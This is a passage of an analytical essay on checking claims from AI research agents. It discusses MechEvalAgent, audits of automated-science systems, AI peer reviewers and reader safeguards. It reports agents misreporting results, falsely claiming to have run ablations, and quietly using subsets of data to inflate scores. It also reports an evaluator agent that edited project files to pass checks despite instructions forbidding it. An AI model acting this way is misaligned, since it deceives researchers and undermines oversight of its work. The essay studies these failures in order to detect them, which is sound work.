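The volume of work is another reason people stop checking. Ziadeh and Knoche note that complex tasks and mental fatigue increase reliance on AI even among people with relevant knowledge. At 2.2 hours per check, checking one claim about each of the 26 heads in the Mary and John circuit would take 57 hours, and doing the same for the 163 components in Khan and colleagues' benchmark would take 359 hours, or about nine working weeks. Agents can produce accounts on that scale overnight, so even a researcher who cares about accuracy has to leave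 most claims unchecked.

A researcher with one day a week for checking has time for three claims, so a fourth goes unchecked even if it is worth checking. It makes sense to check the claims with the highest expected loss. But if the researcher judges the risk by how each report reads, the three checks will go to the claims that sound doubtful, and a well-written error may never be checked.

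## What experts missed when they rechecked interpretability findings

Researchers can also miss faults in a claim they have checked. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had experts and an AI evaluator check the same 30 interpretability projects. Both had the report and the code, and could run the code. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project and missed faults that the evaluator found.

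### Thirty projects and one checklist

The team's own research agent, which runs on Goodfire's Scribe, produced 20 of the projects. It received the goal and hypothesis of a published study for ten of them, such as the one on the Mary and John circuit, and had to retest the hypothesis. It received only an open question for the other ten, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write a specified number of words. The last ten projects were the public code and data behind papers by human researchers.

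Each agent project came with a plan, the code, a walkthrough of the code and a report. For the human projects, the team took the plan and the claims from the paper. The plan records what the researcher intended to do, so a checker can notice an unannounced change of method.

| Dimension | What the checklist asks |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Does the code follow the plan? Are the effects more than trivial? Are the main choices justified? Do the main results have error bars or a statistical test? Did the agent pursue the goal it was given? |
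| Reproducibility | Does each block of code run, compute what it should and add something new? Can someone rebuild the experiment from the plan and code? Do the repeated results come within 5% of the originals and lead to the same conclusions? |
| Generalisability | Does the finding hold in at least one example on another model, and on new data? Does a new method work on a similar task? |

Each checklist item is marked pass or fail. The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, is built on Claude Code and divides the checklist among several specialised agents. One agent repeats the experiments in a fresh session, using the plan and the code but not the report, so that it cannot copy the conclusions. Another compares the new results with the originals. The team ran each evaluation three times, and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs.

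The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each project. They worked from the same checklist and instructions, which included repeating the experiments. Their assessments took an average of one hour for replications, 2.3 hours for open-ended projects and 3.35 hours for human projects. MechEvalAgent typically took less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one.

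### Three conclusions and the runs behind them

In one project, the research agent tried to replicate the Mary and John circuit, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the proposed circuit retained. A circuit that explains the behaviour should retain most of it, but this one retained −4.2%, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still wrote that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

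The agent had completed all five steps of its plan, so a reader who checked only for completeness would have been satisfied. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent repeated a conclusion it had memorised. The published circuit does exist, so the bad result may come from a bug or from picking the wrong heads. Either way, this experiment did not support the hypothesis.

In another project, an agent studied how a model handles questions that cannot be answered from the text it is given. The agent proposed a circuit and ablated it, then ablated randomly chosen parts of the model. This comparison is a good test because switching off almost anything does some damage, but switching off an important circuit should do much more than switching off a random set. Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of the random ablation, yet the agent still claimed that the circuit was important.

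The experts did notice a weakness in both projects, but they wrote only that the justification was insufficient, whereas MechEvalAgent cited the −4.2% and the 0.73. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to build on the results, because "insufficient justification" could mean that the methods section needs another sentence, while the two figures show that the claims failed their own tests.

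The third project replicated work on how GPT-2 completes acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 when it evaluated its circuit. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and got 0.72 in all three of its runs, which was outside the 5% tolerance. The results differed because one line of the agent's code used only the first 20 examples. The agent had not explained this choice, and the expert found no problem here.

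This is the mildest of the three faults and the only one the expert missed completely. The circuits from the two runs overlapped, and the full data gave a better result than the agent reported, so the agent had not exaggerated. But the same line of code could just as easily have raised the score. An expert could have read that line in a moment, but had no particular reason to check it until a second run gave a different number.

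Tan, one of the paper's authors, showed an example in which an agent working on a task like the Mary and John one wrote a "validation" step that ran no experiment. The step only looked up whether a component was on the list the agent had started from. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) also describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none, and that presented non-causal checks as causal. Such reports still contain the words "ablation" and "validation", so a reader who only looks for those words will miss these problems.

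### What the failure rates count

MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the projects and at least one coherence failure in 80%. These failures include much more than wrong findings, so the figures don't measure the share of findings that are wrong.

The item on error bars and statistical tests is enough to produce the 80%, since 24 of the 30 projects failed it, including all 20 agent projects and four of the ten human ones. Seven projects failed on justification, seven on following the plan and two on the size of the effects. The average over all the consistency items implies that only one project failed the item on whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and that was the Mary and John replication. That count is probably too low. The project with the 0.73 apparently passed this item because the evaluator treated the contradiction as a problem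 of justification.

The reproducibility figure includes many crashes. Agents often tried to patch an attention head with an array of the wrong shape, got an error and fixed it in the next block. A crash doesn't harm the conclusion once it is fixed, but the first block still fails the item on whether code runs.

Requiring three passes also raises the figure. If a single run wrongly fails a sound item one time in 20, the chance of at least one wrong failure is 14% over three runs on that item (1 − 0.95³) and 79% over three runs on each of ten items (1 − 0.95³⁰). The real effect must be smaller, because these calculations assume independent errors and the three runs usually agreed with each other. When Bai and colleagues counted a failure only if at least two runs agreed on it, more projects passed, and agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%, from 86.4% for the replications and 80.5% for the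 other two groups.

The human projects did only slightly better than the agents' projects, passing 78.9% of the checks compared with 75.0% for the agents' replications and 75.7% for their open-ended projects. At least eight of the ten human projects must have failed at least one reproducibility check. One published project, on removing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper. Another included a notebook that would not open. Gaps like these prevent anyone from rechecking the findings, though they do not make the findings wrong. The human researchers' clearest advantage was in reporting statistical uncertainty, which six of their ten projects did properly and none of the agents' projects did.

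### How much the experts overlooked

The experts recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had not recorded.

| | Found by MechEvalAgent | Not found by MechEvalAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the experts | 67 | 20 |
| Not found by the experts | 51 | unknown |

The experts and the evaluator together found 138 failures. The experts found 87 of them (63%) and the evaluator found 118 (86%), but both found only about half. This is consistent with their agreement of over 80% on the whole checklist, which also counts the items that both marked as passes.

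The table allows a rough estimate of its unknown cell, the number of failures that both MechEvalAgent and the experts missed. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the failures that the experts found. If the 118 failures it caught were also 77% of all failures, the total was about 153, and both missed about 15. The true number missed is probably higher, since a fault that is hard for one checker to find is likely to be hard for the other. Both also used the same checklist, so the estimate leaves out faults that no item covers. Bai and colleagues mention that MechEvalAgent seemed to find even more problems without the checklist.

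The count of 51 may also exaggerate what the experts missed. They and MechEvalAgent disagreed most about whether code was redundant. Agents often copy a block of code and run it on different inputs where a programmer would write a function. MechEvalAgent failed projects for this and the experts didn't. They agreed on this item for only 30% to 40% of projects, which leaves 18 to 21 disagreements. If these are among the 51, more than a third of the "missed" failures are repeated code that the experts had probably seen and thought harmless.

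The comparison was also uneven because the evaluator had three attempts at each project and the expert had one. The count of 51 is uncertain too. An appendix to the paper gives averages of 1.57, 2.83 and 0.17 failures per project that only the evaluator found, which add up to about 137 over 30 projects, and Bai and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Afterwards, the experts rated their agreement with the evaluator's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on every dimension. This suggests they accepted most of the extra failures once they saw them. But they rated only the first of the three runs, so nobody rated failures that appeared only in the second or third. They were also rating their own system, and a language model's confident, specific explanations may have swayed them.

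The acronym project is still a clear miss. Only the evaluator found 22.6% of the coherence failures, 55.3% of the reproducibility failures and 57.1% of the generalisability failures, though there were few generalisability failures and all were in human projects. A reader can judge coherence mostly from the documents, while checking the other two takes hours of running code. The experts knew the field well enough to write the checklist, so the gap is most likely because they ran out of time or patience for the slow parts, as Bai and colleagues also think.

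A check can therefore miss errors even when the expert runs the code. If the 2.2-hour check in the earlier example found only 63% of errors, the break-even risk would rise from 11% to about 17%. This adjustment is rough because most of the failures in this study were not false claims about mechanisms. For the same reason, nobody can calculate what share of wrong claims these experts accepted.

The experts made at least one false accusation. They criticised an agent for switching to a larger version of GPT-2 without a reason, but the code showed that it switched only if the first model failed to load. An expert also caught an error that the evaluator missed. An agent had credited a neuron with an effect of +0.13 on following multilingual instructions, but the figure came from the translation task alone, and the claim required an average over the whole task. This error is much like the one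 with the 20 acronyms, so experts can notice errors of this kind.

### Judging without running the code

Bai and colleagues tested two restricted versions of the evaluator to see how much running the code helps. One did a narrative-only review, judging the research from the final report alone. The other could read the whole repository but not run anything. Each agreed with the experts about 45% of the time on average, far less often than the full version.

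The restricted evaluators scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on pass-or-fail items because they marked too many items as fails, especially on replication and generalisability. They were too suspicious, which is the opposite of overreliance. The checklist's wording probably explains much of this. Someone who cannot run the code cannot confirm that it runs, and the checklist has no "can't tell" option.

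Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, found an error in the other direction. They studied machine-learning research by two automated systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of the AI Scientist. The systems had to develop methods for sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The team invented the task so that the systems could not have memorised results for it.

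Some of the faults would be very hard to see in a finished paper. In one test, the team secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data at random. No method can predict a random reversal, so a valid score should not be much above 80% or 70%, respectively. An earlier version of the study (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists the scores for each run. The AI Scientist reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs, it had used a subset of the data or made up its own, and the papers it wrote did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either.

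The systems also sometimes used final test scores to choose which experiment to report. The researchers gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the one that had done worst in training and validation now had the best test score. After the change, the AI Scientist picked that candidate in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, just as a student's best mark out of five attempts overstates what the student knows. The resulting paper includes only the chosen experiment, so readers cannot tell how it was selected.

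Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to audit projects for five faults, including these two. Half of the projects had the fault in question. With only the manuscript, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time, which is barely better than chance. With the code and the logs as well, it was right 81.5% of the time. The F1 scores were 0.42 and 0.81. On evenly split data, these figures imply roughly the following:

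| The auditor had | Flawed projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript only | 34% | 26% |
| Manuscript, code and logs | 79% | 16% |

So this auditor missed about two-thirds of the flaws when it had only the manuscript, whereas Bai and colleagues' report-only evaluator reported failures everywhere. In both studies the text gave the model too little evidence, and the form of the question seems to have decided which way it erred. Luo and colleagues asked whether a particular flaw was present, and a model that finds no sign of one will tend to answer no. Bai and colleagues asked whether the work met a standard, which a model will tend to deny if it finds no proof. Someone reading a colleague's or an agent's report is usually looking for signs of a problem, so Luo and colleagues' result may be closer to what happens in practice. Neither study tested people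 who had only the report.

The audit has other limits. The team planted all the examples of two of the five faults and some examples of a third, and a planted fault may be easier to find in the code than a natural one. The auditor's instructions also named the fault to look for, which a reader would not know. The false alarms would matter more in a laboratory where faults are less common. If 10 of every 100 projects had a given fault, the auditor with full records would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 90.

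### Checking the evaluator

MechEvalAgent is a language model that writes reports about experiments, so it has some of the same faults as the agents it checks. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team had to restrict its access. It also tended to use ambiguities in the checklist as a reason to pass an item, which Bai and colleagues describe as a reluctance to give negative feedback. When told to run the exact code, it sometimes ran only certain functions or altered the copy without saying so.

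Repeating an experiment can miss flaws in its plan. The agent that repeated the work used the same model as the agent that first did it, and it followed the original plan and code. It could discover that a number changes when someone follows the instructions properly, as in the acronym project. But if the plan treats a logit-lens reading as proof of what a layer causes, a second run will produce the same reading and may well lead to the same wrong conclusion. Tan says the field does not yet know how to evaluate an evaluator like this one.

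Experts may also accept an AI's reading of the code without checking it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the code, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have done so. Another thought the AI seemed right about a missing check but admitted to not having gone through all the code. That scientist relied on the AI's account much as a reader relies on an agent's report.

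People can still work well with such a tool. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI system that can run a paper's code and link each criticism to evidence. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers identified 9.4 issues per paper with the system and 5.6 without it, and they took 74.1% less time when they used it. The higher count is an improvement only if the reviewers confirmed the tool's findings, and working faster left them less time to do that.

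All of these checks depend on what the researchers release. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, found that 83% of them release code but only 38% release execution traces and the random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly. Readers with only the code can find a line that keeps just the first 20 examples, but they usually need the trace to find out that an agent ran five experiments and reported the best one.

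## How reviewers judge machine-written papers

Peer reviewers usually judge a paper from the manuscript, and few run the code. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor missed about two-thirds of flaws when it worked from the manuscript alone. But human reviewers are specialists whose job is to find faults, and several usually read each paper, so they ought to be harder to mislead than a single hurried reader.

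### One machine-written paper out of three

The developers of the AI Scientist, an automated system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results and the practical limits of deep learning. The system had chosen the hypotheses, run the experiments and written every word. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

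One paper, about a training method that had not worked as hoped, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The developers had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that passed, so the organisers never made a final decision on the successful one and could in theory have rejected it.

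The acceptance is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Even if each of the three papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, there would be a 66% chance of at least one getting in (1 − 0.7³).

The reviewers had to decide whether a modest negative result was worth discussing at a workshop, and it may well have been, so the acceptance isn't evidence that they were fooled, either. The developers reviewed the papers themselves and similarly concluded that one deserved a place at the workshop and none deserved a place at the main conference. They also found some embarrassing mistakes, such as crediting the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who published it in 1997.

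The reviewers also saw a screened sample. Clune reports that people picked out the system's most promising output at every stage. They chose the final three papers based on whether the idea suited the workshop, the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and the formatting was right. So people who could look at the code had already removed many of the failures before review, whereas a researcher who opens a folder of overnight reports gets them unscreened.

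That screening may have to catch wrong or invented numbers as well as code that fails. Sakana announced the system's first version in autumn 2024 at a price of about $15 a paper, and Beel and colleagues studied it in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). According to a summary of their results in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. Keeping every project whose code ran would have let all four through.

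Some manuscripts also had unfinished sections, missing figures or thin coverage of earlier work, and the system presented established techniques as new. A reviewer can see that a section is unfinished but can't tell by looking that a number is wrong. Visible faults are also the easiest for developers to screen for. When Sakana reviewed its three workshop papers, for example, it checked for missing figures, missing citations and formatting errors. Better screening of this kind would make papers look more reliable without making their numbers more accurate. This evidence comes from only seven manuscripts, written by a system that newer ones have long since overtaken, and it shows which faults the papers had, not which ones reviewers missed.

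### Authors who could not explain their papers

The author who submits a machine-written paper should have read it before it reaches a reviewer. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), looked into this in August 2026. He picked ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to discuss them. According to TMLR's summary of his post, *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*, most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. A Chinese-language account, 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), gives the details.

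| What happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| The author withdrew the paper | 1 |
| The author said they were too busy to talk | 1 |
| The author missed the appointment | 1 |
| The author could not answer basic questions | 3 |
| The author could explain the main ideas but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| The author answered everything | 1 |

The basic questions were about the problem the paper addressed, its notation and its claimed results. Two of the three authors who failed them seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers. The third could not find where the paper supported several key results from its abstract. All three were sole authors, so there was no co-author who might have understood the paper instead.

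The author who answered everything had also made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions, which Shah found and the author acknowledged. Someone who understands a paper is able to check it but may not have done so. This case may be more relevant than the three worst ones to a researcher who puts their name to an agent's claim about an attention head.

The trial cannot show how common any of this is among TMLR's authors. Shah informally picked only ten papers, and editors had already judged all of them unfit for review. He also did not establish that AI wrote them. The most direct sign came afterwards, when two authors who had failed the basic questions emailed him answers that the detection tool Pangram rated as entirely AI-written. Those ratings apply to the emails, not the papers, and they depend on the tool's settings. When the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning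 conference, changed the length of text that Pangram examines at a time, the share of papers it scored at 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

Shah spent about three hours on each of eight papers, or 20 to 25 hours in total, including the one whose author missed the appointment. He used a language model to help him understand them. Few journals could spend that long on every submission, so Shah and three colleagues built greCAPTCHA, which generates questions about a paper and marks the author's answers. For example, authors may have to explain a design choice that the paper doesn't justify, or name conditions under which the method would fail.

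Thirty-one researchers each answered questions about a paper of their own and one they did not know. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions hardly distinguished the two, because people could look up the answers in the paper. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper before the test and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own. This is a single case, but it suggests that an explanation may be of little help with questions it did not cover.

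The system's lowest error rate was about 20%, so it could fail one genuine author in five. Some participants complained that they were asked about parts their co-authors had done, or that the marking was too rigid. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that the journal will nevertheless use the system from January 2027 to interview authors about some submissions before review.

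### More papers for the same reviewers

Submissions to TMLR tripled in the year to June 2026, and those by single authors rose thirteenfold. The journal now rejects about 53% of submissions without review, up from about 6% in 2023.

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what such growth does to reviewing. Each reviewer either assesses papers carefully or relies on cheap signs of merit. The quick way pays off for the reviewer when

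time saved per paper × number of papers > value the reviewer places on accuracy + other costs of judging quickly

More papers increase the left-hand side and leave the right-hand side unchanged. Authors also choose between work designed to win acceptance and riskier, more exploratory work. Quick reviewing favours work designed to win acceptance, which is also easier to produce, so authors submit more of it and the reviewers' load grows again. If both effects are strong enough, the model has two stable outcomes, one with mostly careful reviewing and one with mostly quick reviewing. Once a community is stuck with mostly quick reviewing, it helps little if only a few reviewers or authors change their habits. Liu and colleagues ran the model with illustrative numbers and present it as a warning, not a forecast for any particular conference. The same pressure would apply inside a laboratory if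 its agents produced more reports each month for the same few readers.

Smooth prose need not be one of the quick signs of merit. TMLR's editors complain that current AI writing is often convoluted and full of jargon, and in August 2026 they put more weight on clear writing when deciding what to accept. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* now require that human readers can understand a paper's main findings. ICLR reviewers likewise gave lower scores in 2024 to AI-assisted papers with more complex language. Machine-written prose seems to have bothered these reviewers and editors more than it persuaded them. But neither they nor the workshop's reviewers judged the same findings in better and worse prose, so their decisions cannot show how much the writing mattered. A model that learned to write clearly would also meet the new criterion even if its experiments were no better.

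### AI reviewers that read only the text

Conferences and developers increasingly use language models as reviewers, and the models make different mistakes from people. The AI Scientist includes an Automated Reviewer, which writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. Clune compares its decisions with ICLR's actual ones, then compares the result with a 2021 NeurIPS experiment that measured how much human reviewers agreed with one another.

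| Reviewer | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a reviewer agrees with the conference's acceptances and how often it agrees with the rejections. On this measure the Automated Reviewer does as well as people, and Clune describes the two as comparable. But people rejected about half of the papers that other reviewers had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. The Automated Reviewer's errors are worse for anyone worried about accepting wrong claims.

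The comparison is limited because conferences reject many sound papers for being dull or unoriginal, so their decisions don't show whether a paper is correct. The two conferences also accepted different shares of papers, and a stricter cutoff might make the Automated Reviewer's errors look more like those of human reviewers.

Liu and colleagues note that AI reviewers can also give a paper a higher score when only its presentation has changed. They cite an adversarial test in which some AI reviewing systems accepted up to 82% of papers that reported experiments nobody had run. Some of the reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance, so a reader who looked only at the score would have missed the warning.

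In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe their own system, which starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a way to improve the method, and writes up the result. An AI reviewer called DeepReviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with averages of 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from three earlier systems. The lowest average went to version 2 of the AI Scientist, which wrote the paper that had passed human review at the workshop, although DeepReviewer may not have scored that paper.

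Despite the high scores, Miyai and colleagues list fabricated descriptions and the pursuit of review scores for their own sake among the risks they encountered. They point out that a reviewer who sees only the text cannot detect a mismatch between the text and the results. Suppose a model writes in a paper that switching off an attention head lowered accuracy from 86% to 34%, when the logged accuracy fell only to 80%. The claim is plausible, and it matches the paper's table because the same model wrote both. Even a more skilled reviewer could not catch the error without the log.

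Some mismatches involve no false statement. Jr. AI Scientist revises its method until it beats the original, for up to 50 rounds. If results vary by chance from run to run, a method exactly as good as the original will beat it about half the time, and at least once in five tries about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). A paper could report the winning score accurately without mentioning the earlier attempts.

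Miyai and colleagues also submitted papers to Agents4Science, a conference founded in 2025 for research done mainly by AI. The reviewers there pointed out limitations that the DeepReviewer scores had not shown. *Research Analysis*, which is undated, compares three AI reviewers that appear to be the ones the conference used. Their average scores on a six-point scale were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, and the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart for 49% of papers.

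The average gap between the highest and lowest score was 2.4 points. Most of that gap could come from differences in strictness, since the most generous reviewer averaged 1.9 points more than the harshest. The reviewers may have agreed more closely on which papers were better than on what scores to give. A single AI reviewer's score means little to a reader who doesn't know how that reviewer usually scores.

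### When AI reviews beat expert ones

Strong evidence also favours AI reviewers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared 134 expert reviews of 124 papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The expert reviews came from rapidPeer, a service started at Harvard that pays academics well to comment on drafts before the authors send them to a journal. These reviewers had much better conditions than journal reviewers usually have. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their expert review as high or very high.

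In one version of the test, Claude received the same instructions as the human reviewers and no extra tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which review was better, and former editors of major journals judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which review was Claude's. King and Worthington had expected a mixed result, but the AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. The AI reviews contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate.

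An AI judge might prefer AI-written reviews for their style, a problem that readers of polished reports share. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite one covering 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a test by the team behind CMU Paper Reviewer, for which scientists had judged each criticism separately, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The results may not conflict, because GPT-5.2 is older than Claude Opus 4.8, and the scientists assessed individual points while King and Worthington's judges compared whole reviews.

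King and Worthington's result is about the quality of reviews and does not show whether the papers' claims were true. They count a reviewer's claim as incorrect when it gets the manuscript wrong, so a reviewer who repeats a false ablation figure from the manuscript has not made an error by their count. They also did not measure whether the papers improved after being revised in response to the reviews.

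Careful readers can still catch a weak empirical claim when the weakness shows in the text, such as a causal claim based only on a logit-lens reading. AI reviewers are probably well suited to this. The computer scientist James Zou finds that they excel at spotting gaps but that judgement calls still need people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026). Discovering that a reported ablation gave a different result or was never run requires another kind of check, such as rerunning the code, as MechEvalAgent does.

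### Fewer errors found in mathematics papers

Reading alone can settle more in mathematics than in any other field. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large test in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from recent papers and search for counterexamples, which are cases where a theorem fails. They then had each counterexample verified and graded by severity.

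| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge: the meaning is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |

The fall in major errors is uncertain because only two of the 137 papers from August and September (1.46%) had them. The true rate for those months could plausibly be as high as 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much more certain.

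Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that authors had begun to run AI checks and fix what they found before posting, as colleagues have told him they do. If so, AI review is already making published mathematics more reliable. But he also suggests that part of the fall may be because more papers now contain AI-generated arguments, in which a model may have a harder time finding errors. In that case, some of the errors would still be there.

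The second explanation probably isn't enough by itself. Just over a quarter of papers in those two months acknowledged using AI. If the model had missed every major error in a quarter of the papers and the true error rate had stayed the same, the rate it found would have fallen only to about 4.5%. This estimate assumes that authors disclosed their use of AI. The later sample also had just two major errors, so even a rate of 4.5% can't be ruled out.

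Neither explanation easily applies to claims about mechanisms. A counterexample refutes a theorem no matter who wrote the paper or how well, and anyone can verify it without the author's data. A claim about an attention head can also have counterexamples, but someone has to run the network to find them. Haklay and colleagues ran Pythia-160M and found that its supposed previous-token head often attends elsewhere, which no reviewer could have worked out from the original paper.

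## Which safeguards change what readers accept

Few readers will rerun every experiment behind an agent's report, so laboratories need ways to help them tell right claims from wrong ones as they read. Making readers warier is easy but may not help. In the earlier example, a reader of polished reports accepted 69 of 70 right claims and 27 of 30 wrong ones. If a warning made that reader accept a third fewer of each, they would accept 46 right claims and 18 wrong ones. The wrong-claim acceptance rate would fall from 90% to 60%, but false trust, the share of accepted claims that are wrong, would stay at 28%. The reader would also judge only 58 of the 100 claims correctly, down from 72.

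A safeguard improves appropriate reliance only if it helps readers tell right claims from wrong ones. Showing readers arguments for and against an answer, for instance, lowered their acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally, compared with showing them a reasoning trace. A study that measures only trust, or only overreliance, can't show whether a safeguard helps readers make this distinction.

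### Linking each claim to its evidence

PaperTrail is a display that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches them to claims in the scientific papers the answer draws on. Users can see which of the answer's claims have a match and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this display on 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA. Each did one task with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary display, which showed the source passage when they clicked on a highlighted sentence. Both tasks were to improve an AI-written draft of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration, which they did not know well.

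| Average score | Ordinary display | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail than with the ordinary display, but reliance and confidence did not differ significantly. People who trusted the model more tended to edit the draft less when they used the ordinary display (r = 0.57), but trust and editing were almost unrelated when they used PaperTrail (r = 0.06).

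Participants' comments suggest why their doubts did not lead to more editing. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. Some found the panels cluttered on a laptop screen. One participant made no edits and spent the time asking questions to check the answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think learning the display took effort that participants would otherwise have put into editing. They also suggest that some participants left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to alert them to any problem.

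PaperTrail also created work for its users because it analysed the chatbot's answers, not the draft. Anyone who doubted a sentence in the draft had to ask the chatbot about it, inspect the answer and apply the result to the draft. A display attached directly to an agent's report would avoid these extra steps.

The reliance score is also a crude measure. It is based on edit distance, the number of words someone adds, deletes or replaces:

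reliance = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer version)

The calculation ignores very common words. If a report has 200 other words and a reader changes "causes" to "accompanies" in its main claim, the reliance score is 0.995, even though the reader has rejected the claim. Someone who rewords half the report but keeps the false claim scores about 0.5. A reader who checks everything and finds no fault scores 1, and so does someone who never reads the report.

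Nobody graded the edited drafts, so the study cannot show whether participants removed more errors with PaperTrail. With only 26 people, the margin of error on the difference in reliance is probably about ±0.1. The team also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some of them because slow responses had kept them from using the display properly, so the results leave out some of the people for whom checking was hardest.

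### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting a suggestion at a glance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 American online workers. For each photographed meal, the workers had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

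Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs, in which they committed to an answer first, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

| Identifying the ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
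| Answered correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

These figures imply that people followed the AI's right suggestions about 72% of the time when the suggestions appeared immediately and 67% with forcing. Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points and of right ones by about 5, so reliance became more appropriate. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If half its suggestions had been wrong, the same rates would have given 47% correct answers with forcing and 40% without.

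The benefit was smaller for the whole decision, including the replacement. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of correct decisions from 3% to 9%, but did not significantly reduce the share of people who followed the AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study is evidence for cognitive forcing in general rather than for deciding first in particular.

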